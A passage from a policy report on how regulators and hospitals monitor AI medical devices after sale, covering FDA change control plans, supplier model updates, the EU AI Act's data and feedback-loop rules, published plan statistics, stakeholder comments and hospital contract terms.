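The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues strongly that it should, because a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics also argues that the cost of these studies can bankrupt a company. It sells development and regulatory services to device companies, so it has an interest in the answer.

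The weakness of the argument is that monitoring can be slow to detect harm. In the earlier calculation, a test on 200 patients with a disease detected a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75% only about 55% of the time. Patients would be exposed to the worse device while the evidence accumulated. The trade-off is easier to defend for devices whose errors staff can see and correct at once. Lenz adds that the FDA has accepted the principle for other devices but has been reluctant to apply it.

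### When a supplier changes the underlying model

A device maker may not control the foundation model that is the most important part of its product. If the model's supplier releases a new version, the device's answers can change even though the maker has altered nothing. A PCCP suits this situation poorly because the maker can't describe in advance a change that another company hasn't designed yet. Hall Render makes the same point about prompts and retrieved documents.

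The FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to such updates, and Covington gives contracts and technical controls as examples. A contract can require notice or let the maker keep using a fixed version of the model. As a technical control, Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to detect unannounced changes to the model by a cloud supplier.

A nightly test has to allow for normal variation in a model's answers. In the San Diego trial of MedLog, a language model's repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time. At that rate, about 23 of 500 test answers would differ from the previous night's even without an update. If those differences were independent, 40 or more would be very unlikely by chance. Because its questions are fixed, the test would not detect a change in the hospital's patients.

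The FDA has also suggested a voluntary file in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model, such as where the training data came from, known failures, and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file without seeing the confidential information. Innolitics quotes the FDA's concern that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". The file would not approve the model for medical use, and the device maker would remain responsible for the finished device.

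Congress may change the rules first. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft bill that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The draft is open for comment until 1 December 2026.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusually explicit about bad data. It classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic software.

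Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Makers must keep track of where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned them. They must also examine the data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The Act does not set an acceptable error rate, so whoever assesses the device must judge whether the maker's audit of its records is good enough.

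Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires makers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This clearly covers a false prediction of death that leads to palliative care and then to a recorded death. It may not cover a correct alert that prevents the predicted outcome, because that output was not biased, but retraining on the result can do just as much damage. Where appropriate, makers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pretrained components.

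The Act has a counterpart to the PCCP. If the maker of a learning system describes future changes in the first assessment, those changes do not count as substantial modifications, which would require another assessment under the Act. The medical device regulations have their own rules on changes, so this provision alone does not remove the burden that leads many makers to sell static models.

Under the 2024 text, these duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the date in the current legal text before planning around it. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act. Articles 10 and 15 would then affect devices only through later rules made under device law.

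The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Manufacturers must follow general device law, and since June 2025 the rules for Great Britain have required them to monitor their devices more systematically after sale. Northern Ireland largely follows EU device rules. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2023. Neither these principles nor the risk assessment proposed by the MHRA's expert group is binding.

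### How many devices have a plan

Dolin and colleagues' figure of 9% for surveillance plans appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which examined the FDA's public documents for 692 AI devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. The documents for 9.0% of the devices included a prospective study for surveillance after sale.

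This is narrower than having a plan. A maker may monitor its device without running such a study, or may have given the FDA a plan that the public summary omits. Some of the other 91% may therefore be monitored, but a hospital could seldom tell from the public record. The figure is also old, since every device in the review predates the FDA's final guidance on PCCPs and its draft lifecycle guidance.

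More recently, Dabek and colleagues also used FDA databases and counted 43 PCCPs among 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch reports what they found in the plans.

| Element | Share of the 43 plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

About 31 of the 794 devices (4%) therefore had a plan with all four elements on the public record. Low use is not necessarily a failure, because a maker that intends no significant changes doesn't need a plan. But Dabek and colleagues see a possible missed opportunity. They found that makers with different levels of experience could obtain a plan, and they suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified.

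The details on notification matter more to hospitals. Among the plans that covered notification, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and only 30% used direct messages to customers, with some using both. A hospital that does not reread the instructions could miss an update and then spend weeks looking for the cause of an alarm that the update set off.

### Who should monitor

In 2025 the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift in their inputs and outputs. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported more than 100 responses, with respondents disagreeing mainly about who should do this monitoring.

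Device makers opposed a universal duty to monitor. AdvaMed, their largest US trade group, argued that existing quality rules already provide robust surveillance and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that locked models may carry less risk and may not need monitoring after sale. It accepted that self-updating models could need special measures.

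The evidence on locked models contradicts that distinction. Mia's recall rate in Grampian more than doubled on most of the machines after a software update, although Mia had not changed. Continual learning adds risks, but locked models need monitoring too. The objection to duplicate rules is stronger when a device's maker already monitors it than when the quality rules require new tests only after a design change.

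Hospitals want AI devices to be monitored and vendors to be responsible for it. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that hospitals struggle to find flaws in models whose workings they can't see, and that rural hospitals and others with few resources may lack the staff to try. The association wants standards that set vendors' performance measures, the limits that trigger further evaluation, and what vendors must tell users. It also wants incident reports to include differences between the training data and the patients a device now serves, because the current categories cover only malfunction, injury and death.

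The association's position leaves a gap because it would exempt both administrative tools and clinical decision support software from monitoring standards. The Mount Sinai model that predicts missed appointments is administrative, yet it was badly wrong about evening clinics. A hospital that builds its own model also has no vendor to rely on.

Patients asked for more openness. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient advocacy group, told the FDA that patients experience a device's errors as extra visits and tests, and as confusion about why their care changed. Ordinary performance measures rarely capture these effects. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who lives with a chronic illness, asked for disclosure when a model is updated.

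Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the 2026 discussion paper drew hundreds more comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers, AI companies and health systems, asked the FDA to match controls after sale to each device's risk and intended use. It warned that sharp boundaries between risk categories would lead makers to design around the boundaries instead of the risk. The FDA is still asking how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

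Monitoring an algorithm takes both the manufacturer and the hospital. Only the manufacturer can trace a fault to the training data, correct the model and compare results from many hospitals. Results from many hospitals are valuable because a single hospital has few cases. In the earlier example of verification bias, rereading 300 unflagged scans could only place sensitivity between 66% and 96%. If 20 similar hospitals each reread 300 scans, their combined results would narrow that range to about 81% to 88%. But the combined figure could hide a problem at one hospital with a bad scanner, and that hospital is most likely to know when the scanner changed. Only the hospital can connect an alert to what staff did and what happened to the patient.

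In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework for AI systems that perform clinical tasks. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that test, the maker should run the monitoring and be accountable for the model, while the hospital should supply outcomes, report local changes and be able to switch the model off. The EU's AI Act divides responsibilities similarly. Makers must collect and analyse performance data, and hospitals must monitor how the system works, report risks and suspend its use if necessary.

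### What a contract must settle

Hall Render advises organisations that depend on another company's foundation model to check their contracts for version control, audit rights, notice of updates and incident plans. A hospital buying a medical algorithm needs similar terms, and the failures described earlier suggest what they should cover.

| Question | A possible term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
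| Who announces changes? | The maker gives 30 days' notice of a new version, including a supplier's; the hospital reports new scanners, test kits and software before use | An alarm with no known cause |
| Who keeps the logs, and for how long? | The hospital stores every score, not only alerts, until outcomes are known | Missing alarms leave no trace |
| Who supplies and checks the labels? | The hospital rereads 25 unflagged scans a month, and the maker pays | Missed cases never enter the results |
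| Who sees the results? | Both receive them by site, machine and patient group | A good average hides a bad site |
| What happens after an alarm? | The maker replies within two working days; the hospital can suspend the model at once | Each waits for the other to act |
| May the maker train on the hospital's records? | Only with recorded origins, and with a way to find and remove them | One hospital's errors spread to others |
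| What happens when the contract ends? | The hospital keeps its logs, and the maker keeps the versions needed to investigate past errors | Nobody can trace affected patients |

The AI Act generally requires hospitals to keep logs for at least six months, although other laws may require longer. Six months is too short for breast screening, where Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up. A hospital that deleted the model's scores after six months could not compare them with cancers found later.

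Meeting the labelling term takes only about 25 hours a year, assuming a radiologist rereads 25 scans a month at five minutes each. If a small hospital has no radiologist to spare, the contract can require the manufacturer to pay an independent reader. But a contract can't transfer the manufacturer's legal responsibility for its device to the hospital.
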